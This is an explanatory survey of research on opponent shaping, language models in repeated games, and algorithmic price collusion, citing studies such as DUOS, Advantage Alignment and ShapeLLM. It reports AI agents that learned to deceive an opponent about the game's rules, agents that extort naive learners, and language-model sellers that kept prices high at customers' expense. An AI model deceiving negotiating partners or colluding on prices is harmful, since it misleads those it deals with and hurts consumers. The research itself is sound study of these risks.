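Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, searched for the learning rule itself. Their method, DUOS, uses a small network in place of a naive learner's gradient formula. After each 20-round match, the network takes as input how often each outcome occurred, how often the opponent cooperated after each outcome, and what the agent earned. It outputs how much to raise or lower the agent's probability of cooperating after each outcome. The network is not given the opponent's policy, payoffs or method of learning.

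Lee and colleagues found the rule by using it to guide many agents, each starting from a random policy and playing 100 matches, and adjusting it to raise those agents' total reward. In the first stage, 40% of the opponents were copies of the agent, 40% were naive learners and the rest almost always cooperated or almost always defected. Later stages added opponents trained to exploit the rule. Lee and colleagues then froze the rule and tested it in 50-match games.

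With the conventional payoffs, DUOS and a naive learner both began by cooperating in about half the rounds. By the last match, the naive learner cooperated in 92.9% of rounds and DUOS in 16.4%. DUOS earned 4.39 points per round in that match, above the limit of 4.33 for a fixed extortioner with a fully cooperative partner. Over all 50 matches, the naive learner averaged 0.90 points per round, so it would have done better by always defecting.

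Lee and colleagues tested whether DUOS had simply learned a good extortionate strategy and stayed with it. They took the policy that DUOS had reached by the last match and used it, unchanged, from the first match onwards against the same naive learner. The learner then cooperated in only 14.1% of rounds in the last match, and DUOS earned 1.37. The learner's cooperation in the original experiment had therefore come from the way DUOS changed its policy during the game. A player that keeps changing its policy can do considerably better than a fixed one against a naive learner, because the learner is always adjusting to an earlier policy.

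Two copies of DUOS reached 99.8% cooperation in the final rounds. Self-play training had credited each copy with the average of their two payoffs. Because the game is symmetric and both copies use the same rule, this average equals each copy's expected payoff, so the rule can maximise it without lowering its own expected payoff. But averaging also gives the copies a common goal, as sharing a table did in Bertrand and colleagues' proof. Rules from separate training runs also cooperated with each other, so DUOS doesn't need an exact copy of itself to cooperate, but all of those runs used the same method and the same mix of opponents.

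### When different shapers meet

Lee and colleagues also ran a tournament in which separately trained shapers played each other. The table gives the row player's average points per round in the prisoner's dilemma, where steady mutual cooperation would earn each player 3.

| | Against a naive learner | Against M-FOS | Against SHAPER | Against DUOS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Naive learner** | – | 1.08 | 1.57 | 0.90 |
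| **M-FOS** | 3.88 | – | 1.42 | 2.00 |
| **SHAPER** | 3.53 | 1.35 | – | 2.13 |
| **DUOS** | 3.96 | 1.73 | 1.93 | 2.93 |

All three shapers did very well against the naive learner. M-FOS and SHAPER, which had trained only against naive learners, came close to mutual defection with each other. This fits Meulemans and colleagues' account, in which agents that have learned to extort cooperate only after training with one another. A version of M-FOS trained with Lu and colleagues' gradual schedule cooperated almost fully from the first match, but Lee and colleagues paired it only with the agent it had trained alongside. DUOS had the tournament's highest average score, although it earned less than its opponent in six of its eight pairings, much like tit-for-tat in Axelrod's tournaments.

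Chicken was harder for the shapers. In Lee and colleagues' version, both players get 3 if both swerve. If only one swerves, that player gets 1 and the other gets 4. If both go straight, they crash and get 0. DUOS used the rule it had learned in the prisoner's dilemma. M-FOS and SHAPER went straight against it, but DUOS did not swerve, so most rounds ended in a crash. DUOS averaged 0.11 against M-FOS and 0.07 against SHAPER, and neither opponent averaged more than 0.30.

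A DUOS rule trained on Chicken itself yielded to M-FOS instead, which raised its average against M-FOS to 0.98, but M-FOS then averaged 3.87. An agent facing a shaper committed to not yielding in Chicken does better in each round by yielding, but this also rewards the shaper's commitment. If two shapers both refuse to yield, they get the worst outcome in the game, as the LOLA agents did in Lu and colleagues' version.

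### Which results other researchers could reproduce

Before the tournament, Lee and colleagues tried to reproduce each method's published results. They wrote down the pass criteria for nearly all of these checks in advance.

| Method and test | Result | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| LOLA in self-play | −1.04, against a published −1.06 | Matched |
| M-FOS against a naive learner | −0.48 and −0.47, against a published −0.51 | Passed |
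| SHAPER in the prisoner's dilemma | 2.97, with a pass mark of 3.15 | Narrowly failed |
| COALA-PG against naive learners | Learned faster than in the original | Passed |
| COALA-PG in a mixed group | 0.035, with a pass mark of 0.5 | Failed |
| M-FOS self-play in Coins | Succeeded in 1 of 3 runs | Failed |
| LOQA | Succeeded in 1 of 3 runs with the paper's settings and 0 of 3 with the released code's | Failed |
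| Advantage Alignment | Succeeded in 0 of 6 runs | Failed |

Lee and colleagues left the last two methods out of the tournament. Both methods shape an opponent using estimates of how valuable the opponent's moves are to it, which avoids LOLA's second derivatives. Lee and colleagues had to rebuild Advantage Alignment's prisoner's dilemma experiment because no code was available, and the original paper hadn't stated the payoffs. These failures could therefore come from differences in the reconstruction as well as from a weakness in the methods.

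The failure of COALA-PG in a mixed group matters more for explaining cooperation. The agents in Lee and colleagues' reconstruction exploited naive learners, as the original agents had, but didn't learn to cooperate with each other, even with the original number of training steps per update. This method had no released code either, and Lee and colleagues checked only the neural-network version, not the exact calculations in which Meulemans and colleagues first found the effect. Weis and colleagues' experiment supports the same mechanism with a different design, but Meulemans and several of the same colleagues worked on it too. Several separate groups have now supported the claim that shapers learn to extort naive partners, but no independent team has yet confirmed that a mixed population turns extortion into cooperation.

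It is also unclear how well these methods work in larger games. Duque, Ciuca and colleagues (2026) say in *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* that LOLA and M-FOS scale poorly beyond simple games. Their paper uses Advantage Alignment in a simulation of climate investment. DUOS also had trouble in Coins, where its rule could only shrink or reverse an ordinary policy-gradient step. After training, the rule left the step almost unchanged, so DUOS learned like a naive learner and came third of five.

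## Language models as players and as learners

Most of the agents described so far began with a random policy and learned about the game only from its rewards. Large language models, by contrast, start with what they learned from an enormous collection of writing, which includes plenty about the prisoner's dilemma. Developers first train these neural networks to predict the text in that collection, then train them further to follow instructions. To make one play, a researcher writes a prompt that explains the payoffs and lists the moves so far, and the model replies with its next move.

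A released language model's weights stay fixed during play, so it can adapt to its partner only through in-context learning. Training the model on its payoffs from the game changes its weights, and a model that cooperated before such training may not cooperate afterwards.

### Playing move by move

Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025), in *Playing repeated games with large language models*, tested GPT-4, two earlier OpenAI models, Claude 2 and Llama 2 in ten-round games with payoffs of 10, 8, 5 and 0. One opponent was a program that defected in the first round and cooperated in the other nine. GPT-4 never cooperated with it again after the defection. This was the highest-scoring reply, because the program didn't react to GPT-4's moves. Defecting in the last nine rounds earned 90 points, and cooperating would have earned 72.

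Changes of wording made little difference. Akata and colleagues varied the order and names of the options and counted the payoffs in points, dollars or coins. Both players cooperated in at most 10% of rounds under every combination except two, both of which used coins. Telling GPT-4 that the other player sometimes makes mistakes had a larger effect, leading it to cooperate again after a defection. In games with people, asking GPT-4 to predict the other player's move before choosing its own led to more joint cooperation, and more participants believed they were playing a human.

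Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, compared 25 models from seven developers. The models knew that most games lasted ten rounds, and their options were labeled with neutral letters instead of "cooperate" and "defect". Cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% to 71.5% over a group of games that includes four versions of the prisoner's dilemma.

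| Model | All rounds | After the partner cooperated | After the partner defected | Last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 71.5% | 92.8% | 4.5% | 56.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 56.2% | 77.5% | 2.8% | 0% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 1.5% | 2.1% | 1.0% | Below 2.7% |

The difference between the third and fourth columns roughly measures r, the amount by which a partner's cooperation raises the chance that the model cooperates next. In the earlier example with the conventional payoffs, cooperating more raised a learner's payoff once r was above 0.43. The difference is 0.88 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.01 for GPT-5 Nano, so a learner would have good reason to cooperate with Claude Opus 4.6 but not with GPT-5 Nano. Llama 3.3 70B cooperated more often after a defection (22.2%) than after cooperation (14.3%), so a learner would learn to defect against it.

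Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in more than half of its games through round nine and in none of them in round ten, when no opponent could punish it for defecting. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated in most of its final rounds, and Affonso suggests that it treats cooperation as worthwhile in itself. Affonso acknowledges that the model may simply not have applied backward induction, and its moves are consistent with both explanations.

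The comparison between large and small models is uncertain, partly because they didn't all face the same opponents. Nine frontier models played only against fixed strategies such as tit-for-tat, with one trial for each combination of game and opponent. The other 16 models also played each other. A model that reciprocates will cooperate more when its opponents do, so part of the gap between Claude Opus 4.6 and Anthropic's smaller Haiku models, which cooperated about 40% of the time, could be due to their different opponents. The choice of opponents can't explain GPT-5 Nano's low rate, because it hardly ever cooperated even when its partner had just done so.

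Changes between generations are easier to interpret when the models faced the same kinds of opponent. OpenAI's small models went from 50.3% cooperation (GPT-4o Mini) to 6.3% (GPT-5 Mini), while Google's Flash models went from 8.3% (Gemini 2.0) to 28.5% (Gemini 2.5) and then 56.8% (Gemini 3). A company that replaced GPT-4o Mini with GPT-5 Mini would therefore get an agent that defects nearly twice as often. (Affonso writes that it would defect 33 times as often, but that number describes the fall in cooperation from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Nano.)

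### Writing a whole strategy

Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) had models write complete strategies in advance instead of choosing each move. GPT-5.4 Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash each wrote 25 aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral strategies in ordinary language, then turned them into programs. The programs played matches of 1,000 rounds with the conventional payoffs. Zúñiga Bolívar used the scores to simulate populations of 12 players, in which high scorers multiplied until only one of the three attitudes remained. The table gives the share of 500 runs that ended with only aggressive players.

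| Model that wrote the strategies | Equal start | Equal start, 10% errors | Eight of 12 aggressive at the start | Eight of 12 aggressive, 10% errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2% | 24% | 12% | 60% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2% | 20% | 24% | 61% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14% | 31% | 36% | 63% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 2% | 14% | 22% | 52% |
| If payoffs had no effect | 33% | 33% | 67% | 67% |

Aggressive players did worse than chance in every cell, but errors removed most of their disadvantage, much as errors hurt tit-for-tat in the replays of Axelrod's tournament. The remaining runs ended with cooperative or neutral players. The split between those two attitudes is not very informative, because without errors their programs nearly always cooperated with each other and earned almost the same scores.

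Wording mattered more in Zúñiga Bolívar's tests than in Akata and colleagues'. When the prompt described a real-world situation, such as a trade negotiation, without game theory terms, the share of aggressive victories from an equal start rose from 2% to 24% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Asking Claude Sonnet 4.6 to criticise and rewrite its own strategies raised the same share from 2% to 23% for that model. Zúñiga Bolívar warns that this kind of refinement may make aggression more viable, but it also made Claude's aggressive strategies much less aggressive. The gap in cooperation rate between its cooperative and aggressive strategies shrank from 56 to 16 percentage points, and aggressive strategies playing each other averaged 2.43 points instead of 1.00.

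In an earlier study with the same design, 4% of runs with Claude 3.5 Sonnet's strategies and 14% of runs with ChatGPT-4o's ended in aggression. The figure was 2% for both Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 Mini, so the newer models look no more aggressive than the older ones. This doesn't contradict the large shifts that Affonso found, because the researcher asked each model for equal numbers of strategies for the three attitudes. The simulations therefore show which requested strategies win, not which attitude a model would choose. Cooperative strategies also tend to win in such populations without language models, as they did in Stewart and Plotkin's simulations.

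### Comparisons with people

People cooperate more when they expect to meet the same partner again. In *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models*, Gao and Raffo (2026) tested whether five small open models do the same. They used payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0 and published data from people who had played 100 rounds. As in the human experiment, the models chose between blue and yellow. The table includes three of the models.

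| | Same partner throughout | Changing partners |
|---|---|---|
| People | 56.1% | 28.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma 7B | 93% | 88% |
| Phi Mini MoE | 28% | 50% |

Falcon 7B also cooperated in more than 87% of rounds in both conditions, and Llama 3.1 8B, like Phi, cooperated more with changing partners. None of the five models reacted to losing a steady partner as people did. However, the test of changing partners was imperfect because the prompt described an opponent that would change, while the model actually played an agent without memory.

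*Large language models replicate and predict human cooperation* (2025) reports that suitably calibrated language models reproduce human behaviour, averaged over many players, across a range of games. Gao and Raffo's results show that off-the-shelf models do not necessarily match human behaviour in this way.

*Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (de Melo, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest parallel to the experiments in which students played against extortionate and generous programs. Claude 3.5, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o each played 702 games of 20 rounds against scripted zero-determinant opponents. Before each game, the model was told whether its opponent had a cooperative, competitive or unknown reputation. After every round, it was shown a picture of the opponent's face, which might, for example, show joy at exploiting the model.

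On average, the three models and a human comparison group cooperated with generous opponents in 74.4% of rounds. The paper reports 33.4% for extortionate opponents, but this may be an error, because it reports the same figure for opponents with a bad reputation and its other averages imply a rate between 20% and 28%. With either rate, the pattern resembles the German students', who cooperated with generous programs about twice as often as with extortioners. The pattern could arise without resentment, because extortioners defect more often than generous players, so anyone who reciprocates will cooperate with them less.

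De Melo and colleagues also calculated how much of the variation in cooperation each factor accounted for, after setting aside the variation due to the other factors. The opponent's strategy accounted for 95.7% for Claude 3.5, 71.7% for GPT-4o and 31.8% for Gemini 2.0 Flash, but only 18.3% for people. Reputation accounted for 66.0% for GPT-4o and 1.6% for people. Copies of one model vary less than a group of people do, which raises the models' percentages, so Claude 3.5's higher figure doesn't prove that it reacted more strongly than a typical person. GPT-4o's dependence on reputation is still striking, because the opponent's moves soon made that information redundant.

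A second experiment used Claude 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2, which can reason at length before answering. These models relied mainly on strategy and reputation. Unlike some of the older models, they cooperated almost uniformly in a control game where cooperating is always the best move. Their behaviour in the last round ranged from continued cooperation to systematic defection, as it did in Affonso's tests.

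### Cooperation that doesn't respond to incentives

A model that always cooperates with a copy of itself may be reciprocating, or it may cooperate regardless of what the other player does. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) designed a test to distinguish these possibilities, using GPT-5.6 Luna, Grok 4.20, Claude Haiku 4.5, Qwen3-235B and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. Six players each start with 40 units and give 0, 2 or 4 units to a shared pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool ends below 120 units, a catastrophe destroys everyone's remaining units with probability p. The group does best by giving nothing when p is below 1/2, and by giving exactly 120 units in total when p is above 1/2, for example 20 from each player.

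Four of the five models gave about 20 units each at every positive level of risk. Four also contributed when the risk was zero, where giving can only lower a player's payoff. Removing morally loaded phrases from the prompt didn't change this. Stating that only the player's own payoff mattered reduced most models' contributions at zero risk, but only GPT-5.6 Luna then gave little at low risk and a fair share at high risk. When asked separately, several models correctly identified which choice paid more at each level of risk, yet their contributions hardly changed.

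The models were also slow to respond to their partners. When five scripted players gave nothing, the target was out of reach, but no model consistently stopped giving. Huynh and colleagues then simulated users copying the models that earned the most. In a population of six, where everyone plays in the same game, the model that gave the least became more common. In a population of 30, the model that gave exactly its share became more common when the risk was moderate or high. Similarly, extortion in the earlier simulations was advantageous only in very small populations.

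The Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models in all these tests are at least one major version behind those companies' strongest public models of December 2026, which belong to the Claude 5, GPT-6 and Gemini 4 series. The GPT-4 model that Akata and colleagues tested is two behind. Cooperation rates changed so much between earlier generations that the percentages can't be applied to current models.

### What ordinary reward training does

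In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) trained several open models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, with 4 to 8 billion parameters each. Each model played copies of itself and learned from its own rewards through GRPO, a policy-gradient method that makes the model a naive learner. GRPO runs a group of games from the same starting conditions and reinforces the moves that led to higher returns than the group's average.

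One of the three games was a ten-round prisoner's dilemma with the conventional payoffs and moves labelled A and B. All the models started above the mutual-defection payoff and drifted down to it. In the second game, players divided hats, books and balls, and each item's value to each player was public. The models learned to demand all the items, including those worth more to the other player.

The third game, Trust-and-Split, adds conversation and private information. In each of ten rounds, two players divide ten coins. Each player privately receives rock, paper or scissors, and each coin is worth 10 points to the player with the winning hand and 1 point to the other. Each player sends one message and then states how many coins it wants. If the demands total more than ten, the players split the coins in proportion to their demands. Both then see the hands and demands, so a player who lies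 can expect to be found out before the next round.

The two players earn the most together if they report their hands truthfully and leave all the coins to the one who values them more. That player gets 100 points and the other gets nothing, so each averages 50 over many rounds. If both always demand ten coins, they get five each, worth 50 points to one and 5 to the other, so each averages 27.5. The same calculation for the mixed cases gives the row player's other average payoffs.

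| | Other player shares | Other player demands everything |
|---|---|---|
| **Share** | 50 | 25 |
| **Demand everything** | 52.5 | 27.5 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma with a very small temptation. A player with the losing hand gains 5 points by demanding all the coins, while its partner loses 50. Reward training still led the models to demand all ten coins, usually after telling the truth about their hands.

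Piche and colleagues next trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model against a fixed copy of GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger open model from OpenAI, set to a low level of reasoning. After about 50 training steps, the smaller model began to exploit the larger one in Trust-and-Split, sometimes by lying about the rules. When it held scissors against rock, it would claim that scissors beat rock and that it therefore valued the coins more. GPT-OSS-120B would accept this and lower its demand. In an example that Piche and colleagues examined, GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning covered the arithmetic but not whether its partner might be deceiving it.

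The same training also produced an agent that exploited GPT-5 Nano, although that experiment was run only once. GPT-5 Nano almost never cooperated in Affonso's games, but its habit of defecting when choosing between two letters evidently gives it little protection in a game where the opponent can talk. Both targets had fixed weights and couldn't learn from one game to the next. The results therefore show what a learning agent can do to a released model, but not what would happen if the larger model were also learning.

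### Advantage Alignment

To train models that cooperate without being easy to exploit, Piche and colleagues adapted Advantage Alignment, an opponent-shaping method for small networks. An agent's advantage at a given step is how much better its return turned out than expected. Ordinary training makes a move more likely in proportion to its advantage. Advantage Alignment adds a second term, so the weight on agent 1's move at step t becomes

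A₁(t) + βγ × A₂(t) × [γA₁(t − 1) + γ²A₁(t − 2) + …]

- A₁(t) is agent 1's own advantage at this step, which is all that ordinary training uses.
- A₂(t) is the other agent's advantage at the same step. It is positive if the moves turned out better than expected for the other agent.
- The sum in square brackets adds up agent 1's advantages at earlier steps. The discount factor γ gives recent steps more weight.
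- β sets the strength of the whole added term. With β at zero, the method is ordinary training.

The product of A₂(t) and the sum rewards reciprocity. It reinforces moves that help agent 2 when agent 1 has been doing well, and moves that hurt agent 2 when agent 1 has been doing badly. Piche and colleagues set β to 0.5 and γ to 0.9 in the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose agent 1's only earlier advantage was −1, because agent 2 had just exploited it, and its own advantage is now zero whichever move it makes. A move that gives agent 2 an advantage of 2 then gets a weight of 0.5 × 0.9 × 2 × (−0.9), or −0.81, so training makes it less likely. A move that gives agent 2 an advantage of −2 gets a weight of +0.81, so training makes it more likely. If agent 1's earlier advantage had been +1, the signs would be reversed.

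When β was too large, agents sometimes increased the added term by lowering their own advantages, since the product of two negative numbers is positive. Piche and colleagues therefore used the smallest β that reliably kept agents away from greedy play. They also had each agent play half its games against earlier versions of itself. Unlike LOLA, the method needs no second derivatives, which makes it practical for models with billions of parameters.

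In the prisoner's dilemma, agents trained this way averaged 2.96 points with each other, compared with 1.0 when β was zero. The next table gives average payoffs in Trust-and-Split. The "sharing" agents learned from the sum of both players' rewards, and the "greedy" agents learned only from their own.

| Pairing | First agent | Second agent |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy and greedy | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Sharing and sharing | 49.9 | 49.9 |
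| Sharing and greedy | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Advantage Alignment and itself | 41.6 | 41.6 |
| Advantage Alignment and greedy | 26.2 | 30.0 |
| Advantage Alignment and sharing | 44.9 | 37.1 |

The sharing agents did best among themselves and worst against a greedy agent, as expected of agents that never had a reason to punish anyone. Advantage Alignment agents lost only a little to greedy agents, and when paired with sharing agents they took somewhat more than half of the proceeds. Two of the eight training runs ended in greedy play, which lowered the average to 41.6. If those two runs earned 27.5 each, the other six averaged about 46.

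In a stricter test of the Advantage Alignment agents, Piche and colleagues froze them and trained new agents against them by the ordinary method. The new agents learned to cooperate, because the frozen agents punished greedy demands and returned to sharing when their partners did. The same training against GPT-OSS-120B had taught a model to deceive it. Prompting an untrained model to play tit-for-tat produced similar behaviour in the prisoner's dilemma, but not reliable cooperation in the other two games.

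Training requires the other agent's rewards to calculate A₂(t). A developer has these rewards in self-play but would rarely have them for a rival company's agent. After training, the model doesn't need them and acts only on what it can observe.

These results are stronger evidence that Advantage Alignment works than there was before, since Lee and colleagues had failed in all six attempts to reproduce its results with small networks. Duque, who led the original work, is also one of Piche's co-authors, so the new results aren't independent confirmation. The method succeeded only with Qwen 2.5. When the team used the same settings to train Olmo 3, another open model, all three runs broke down and the model began producing malformed text.

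### A language model that shapes another

Advantage Alignment aims at cooperation, whereas Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, tested whether one language model could steer another's learning for its own benefit. Their method, ShapeLLM, adapts M-FOS and SHAPER to language models. Both players were copies of gemma-2-2b-it, a small open model from Google, and each move was a single letter. The payoffs were 4, 3, 1 and 0.

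The opponent, a naive learner, saw only the last round and updated its weights after every 20-round episode. The shaper updated only after five episodes, so it could learn how its moves in one episode affected its opponent's behaviour in the next. The shaper's prompt also included a running count of how often each outcome had occurred. After training, each pair played 100 games of 20 rounds with their weights fixed. Garcia Segura and colleagues repeated the experiment with five random seeds.

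| Game | Two naive learners | Shaper | Shaper's opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Prisoner's dilemma with a bonus for the shaper | 1.00 each | 5.88 | 2.86 |
| Stag hunt | 1.30 each | 3.96 | 3.96 |

In the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, the gap of 3.86 points between the two scores means the shaper defected while its opponent cooperated in at least 96% of rounds. The shaper's extra information doesn't explain this, because both players still ended with scores of 1.00 when a naive learner received a count of the outcomes within each episode. The results were similar when the opponent began with a 25%, 50% or 75% chance of cooperating, although Garcia Segura and colleagues adjusted the shaper's training settings for different opponents.

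Extortion in Press and Dyson's sense can't produce scores like these. Suppose an extortioner cooperates in a share v of rounds with an opponent who always cooperates. The extortioner averages 4 − v and the opponent 3v. Putting these into the extortioner's relation gives

3 − v = χ(3v − 1)

and solving for v gives the extortioner a score of (11χ + 1)/(3χ + 1). With an extortion factor χ of 3, this is 3.4, and the opponent gets 1.8. As χ grows, the extortioner's score approaches 11/3, or about 3.67, and the opponent's falls towards 1. The shaper's 3.96 is well above that limit.

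The opponent averaged 0.10, although it could have earned at least 1 in every round by always defecting. Like M-FOS's naive partner, it earned less than a competent learner can always earn against a fixed extortioner. It cooperated when it would have done far better to defect, so its learning failed, and the shaper profited from that failure.

The course of training suggests how this happened. The shaper first cut its cooperation sharply, then held it at a level that kept the opponent cooperating, and finally reduced it slowly almost to zero. By the last stage the opponent rarely defected, so it had few chances to learn that defecting would now score higher. The opponent's training method also used a low learning rate and penalised changes from the original model's behaviour, which would have slowed its recovery. Garcia Segura and colleagues didn't test these explanations separately. They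 also measured the scores with both players' weights fixed, so the experiment doesn't show how long the shaper could keep its advantage if the opponent kept learning.

The other two games show that the same influence can benefit both players. In the modified prisoner's dilemma, the shaper received 6 instead of 3 for mutual cooperation, while the opponent's payoffs stayed the same. The opponent could still gain a point by defecting against a cooperator, but the shaper taught it to cooperate. In the stag hunt, two players who hunt a stag together get 4 each. A player who hunts hares gets 3 if the other hunts the stag and 1 if both hunt hares. Nine in ten pairs of naive learners settled on hares, but every pair with a shaper settled on the stag.

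Rewarding the shaper with the sum of both players' payoffs worked less well. The shaper then cooperated while its opponent defected. Against a defector, the sum is 4 if the shaper cooperates and 2 if it defects, so punishing the opponent by defecting reduces the shaper's reward by 2 each time. With the bonus for mutual cooperation, the shaper gets 0 by cooperating with a defector and 1 by defecting, so it still has a reason to punish.

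## Pricing algorithms in simulated and real markets

Two shops that sell similar goods face a prisoner's dilemma each time they set their prices. Both earn more if both charge a high price than if both charge a low one, but each can take customers from the other by undercutting. Cooperation in this game means keeping prices high, at the customers' expense. Economists call this collusion, or tacit collusion if the sellers never agreed to it.

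Most of the simulations below use the market in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) or a close variant. Two sellers each pay 1 to supply a unit. Customers prefer lower prices but also differ in taste, and some buy nothing. If each seller sets its most profitable price given the other's price, both charge about 1.47, the competitive price. A monopolist that owned both sellers would charge about 1.92. The table gives the row seller's profit per 100 potential customers if these were the only two prices.

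| | Other seller charges 1.92 | Other seller charges 1.47 |
|---|---|---|
| **Charge 1.92** | 33.7 | 11.8 |
| **Charge 1.47** | 36.8 | 22.3 |

These payoffs have the order T > R > P > S. When the price rises from the competitive level to the monopoly level, each customer who buys pays 0.45 more, but the number who buy falls from 94 out of 100 to 73. Sellers can also choose how far to defect. A seller whose rival charges 1.92 earns the most, 41.2, by charging about 1.66. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) derives the same payoff order for a market with a simpler demand formula.

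### Q-learners that punish price cuts

Calvano and colleagues gave each seller a Q-learning program that could choose among 15 prices and remembered both prices from the last round. The programs explored at random often at first, then less over time. Each pair played until neither program's strategy had changed for 100,000 rounds. The researchers measured profit gain, which is 0% at the competitive profit and 100% at the monopoly profit. Across a wide range of learning and exploration rates, the average gain was between 70% and 90%.

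High prices alone don't show that the programs had learned to cooperate. In an earlier simulation by Waltman and Kaymak, programs kept prices high even when they had no memory and gave no weight to future profits, so they could not punish a defection or be deterred by punishment. Calvano and colleagues therefore tested the response to a price cut by waiting until a pair's strategies had settled, then forcing one seller to undercut for a single round while the other followed its learned strategy.

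The other seller retaliated in the next round. If both had been charging 1.78, the most common price, it cut its price by about 13%, to roughly 1.54. Prices then climbed back, usually within five to seven rounds. The undercutting seller lost 3–4% of its discounted profits on average, and the forced cut was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases. When the forced cut was small, both sellers cut their prices further before raising them again. This may reflect a strategy that accounts for punishment, because a system that simply drifts back to its resting point would not make further cuts.

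Two other results support this interpretation. The profit gain almost disappeared when the programs had no memory, and it fell to 16% when they discounted the future steeply (δ = 0.35). Grim trigger, which works poorly when programs explore, never appeared.

The programs learned slowly. With mid-range settings, a pair needed about 850,000 rounds to settle, or eight years at five minutes per round, although prices began to rise much earlier. Each program also learned a strategy specific to its partner. When Calvano and colleagues paired trained programs with programs they had not trained with, the profit gain dropped from 85% to about 20%, then recovered in less than a tenth of the original training time. The gain was 64% with three sellers instead of two, and 56% with four.

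### High prices without punishment

A learner may also charge a high price because it never discovered that a lower one would earn more. Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, cites work by Abada and Lambin and by den Boer and colleagues in which too little exploration produced prices that only looked collusive. The difference matters because a firm would probably replace a program that overlooked easy profits, but one that had learned to collude would be worth keeping.

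The objection doesn't fully explain Calvano and colleagues' results. The programs' profit gains tended to be larger when they explored more, up to a point, and the forced price cuts show that undercutting was usually unprofitable. In the main experiment, both programs played exact best replies in only about half the sessions. In the rest they came close, with average losses well under 1%, so they were missing little profit.

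Other learning algorithms may not do the same. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) tested seven standard learners in a harsher market, where the cheaper seller gets every customer. After ten million rounds, 20 of the 21 pairings without the UCB algorithm had reached the competitive range. UCB chooses the price with the highest optimistic profit estimate, and two UCB sellers kept prices near the ceiling. UCB learns only from its own profits, so a learned response to a rival's price cuts can't explain these high prices.

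High prices can also persist when both sellers are optimising and neither makes threats. Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues (2024) proved this in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* for markets where one seller commits to a no-regret learning algorithm and the other then chooses its pricing policy. Prices stay high as long as the second seller's policy earns at least as much as random pricing would, even if that policy is a fixed mix of prices that never responds to the first seller.

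A small example shows how a fixed mix of prices can keep the average price high. Suppose a learner and a second seller both produce for free, a customer will pay up to 10, and the cheaper seller makes the sale. The second seller charges 5 in half the rounds and 10 in the rest, at random. If prices are whole numbers, the learner can charge 4 and always sell, earning 4 per round, or charge 9 and sell half the time, earning an average of 4.5, so it learns to charge 9. The second seller then averages 2.5 per round, and customers pay 7 on average, whereas competition would have brought the price down to 1 or 2. If the second seller instead charged 8 in every round, it would make every sale until the learner lowered its price to 7.

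### Language models as sellers

Language models don't need hundreds of thousands of rounds of practice. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put two GPT-4 sellers in Calvano and colleagues' market for 300 rounds. In each round, a seller received up to 100 rounds of past prices, along with its own sales and profits and the notes it had written in the previous round. Its prompt included an instruction to maximise long-run profit but nothing about cooperating or avoiding price wars.

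One prompt included an instruction not to take actions that undermine profitability, and the other included a reminder that pricing below a competitor usually sells more. Both led to prices above the competitive level. With the reminder about undercutting, prices in the last 50 rounds averaged 1.69, about halfway between the competitive and monopoly prices. With the other prompt, prices were higher and profits came close to the monopoly level.

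To test whether the models' notes affected their prices, Fish and colleagues rewound the games to an early round and replaced a seller's notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars. This raised the next price by 0.039 on average, while sentences about undercutting lowered it by 0.038. Concern about price wars therefore contributed to the high prices, though these effects are small.

The evidence of punishment is weaker than for Q-learners. If a rival's price was 10 cents lower, a seller with the more profitable prompt charged only about 1 cent less in the next round, and a seller with the other prompt hardly reacted. Fish and colleagues interpret this as a scheme of rewards and punishments. The responses are consistent with one, but they may be too mild to make undercutting unprofitable.

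In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment with a newer model, GPT-5.2, and the more profitable prompt. The tendency persisted, with prices averaging 1.79.

Lee's experiment gives stronger reasons to doubt that punishment keeps prices high. It put four sellers in the same kind of market for 200 rounds, using the cheapest model from each of four companies with reasoning off or at its minimum. With four sellers, the competitive price is 1.33 and the monopoly price is 2.05.

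| Model used by all four sellers | Average price | Profit gain |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.91 | 79% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 2.29 | 72% |
| DeepSeek Flash | 1.51 | 24% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.62 | −15% |

GPT-5 Nano's profits were low because its prices drifted so high that customers stopped buying. The Claude and Gemini sellers usually settled on a price within the first 30 rounds. After that, across all the markets, they lowered their own price in response to a new undercut only about a fifth of the time. A seller that cut its price to 1.50 while the other three stayed at the monopoly price would have raised its profit from 20 to 34 per 100 customers. In four of the 20 all-Gemini markets, every seller kept its opening price of 3.00 and earned less than half the competitive profit. The sellers described this in their notes as a stable cooperative equilibrium, but poor exploration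 explains these four markets better than learned cooperation does.

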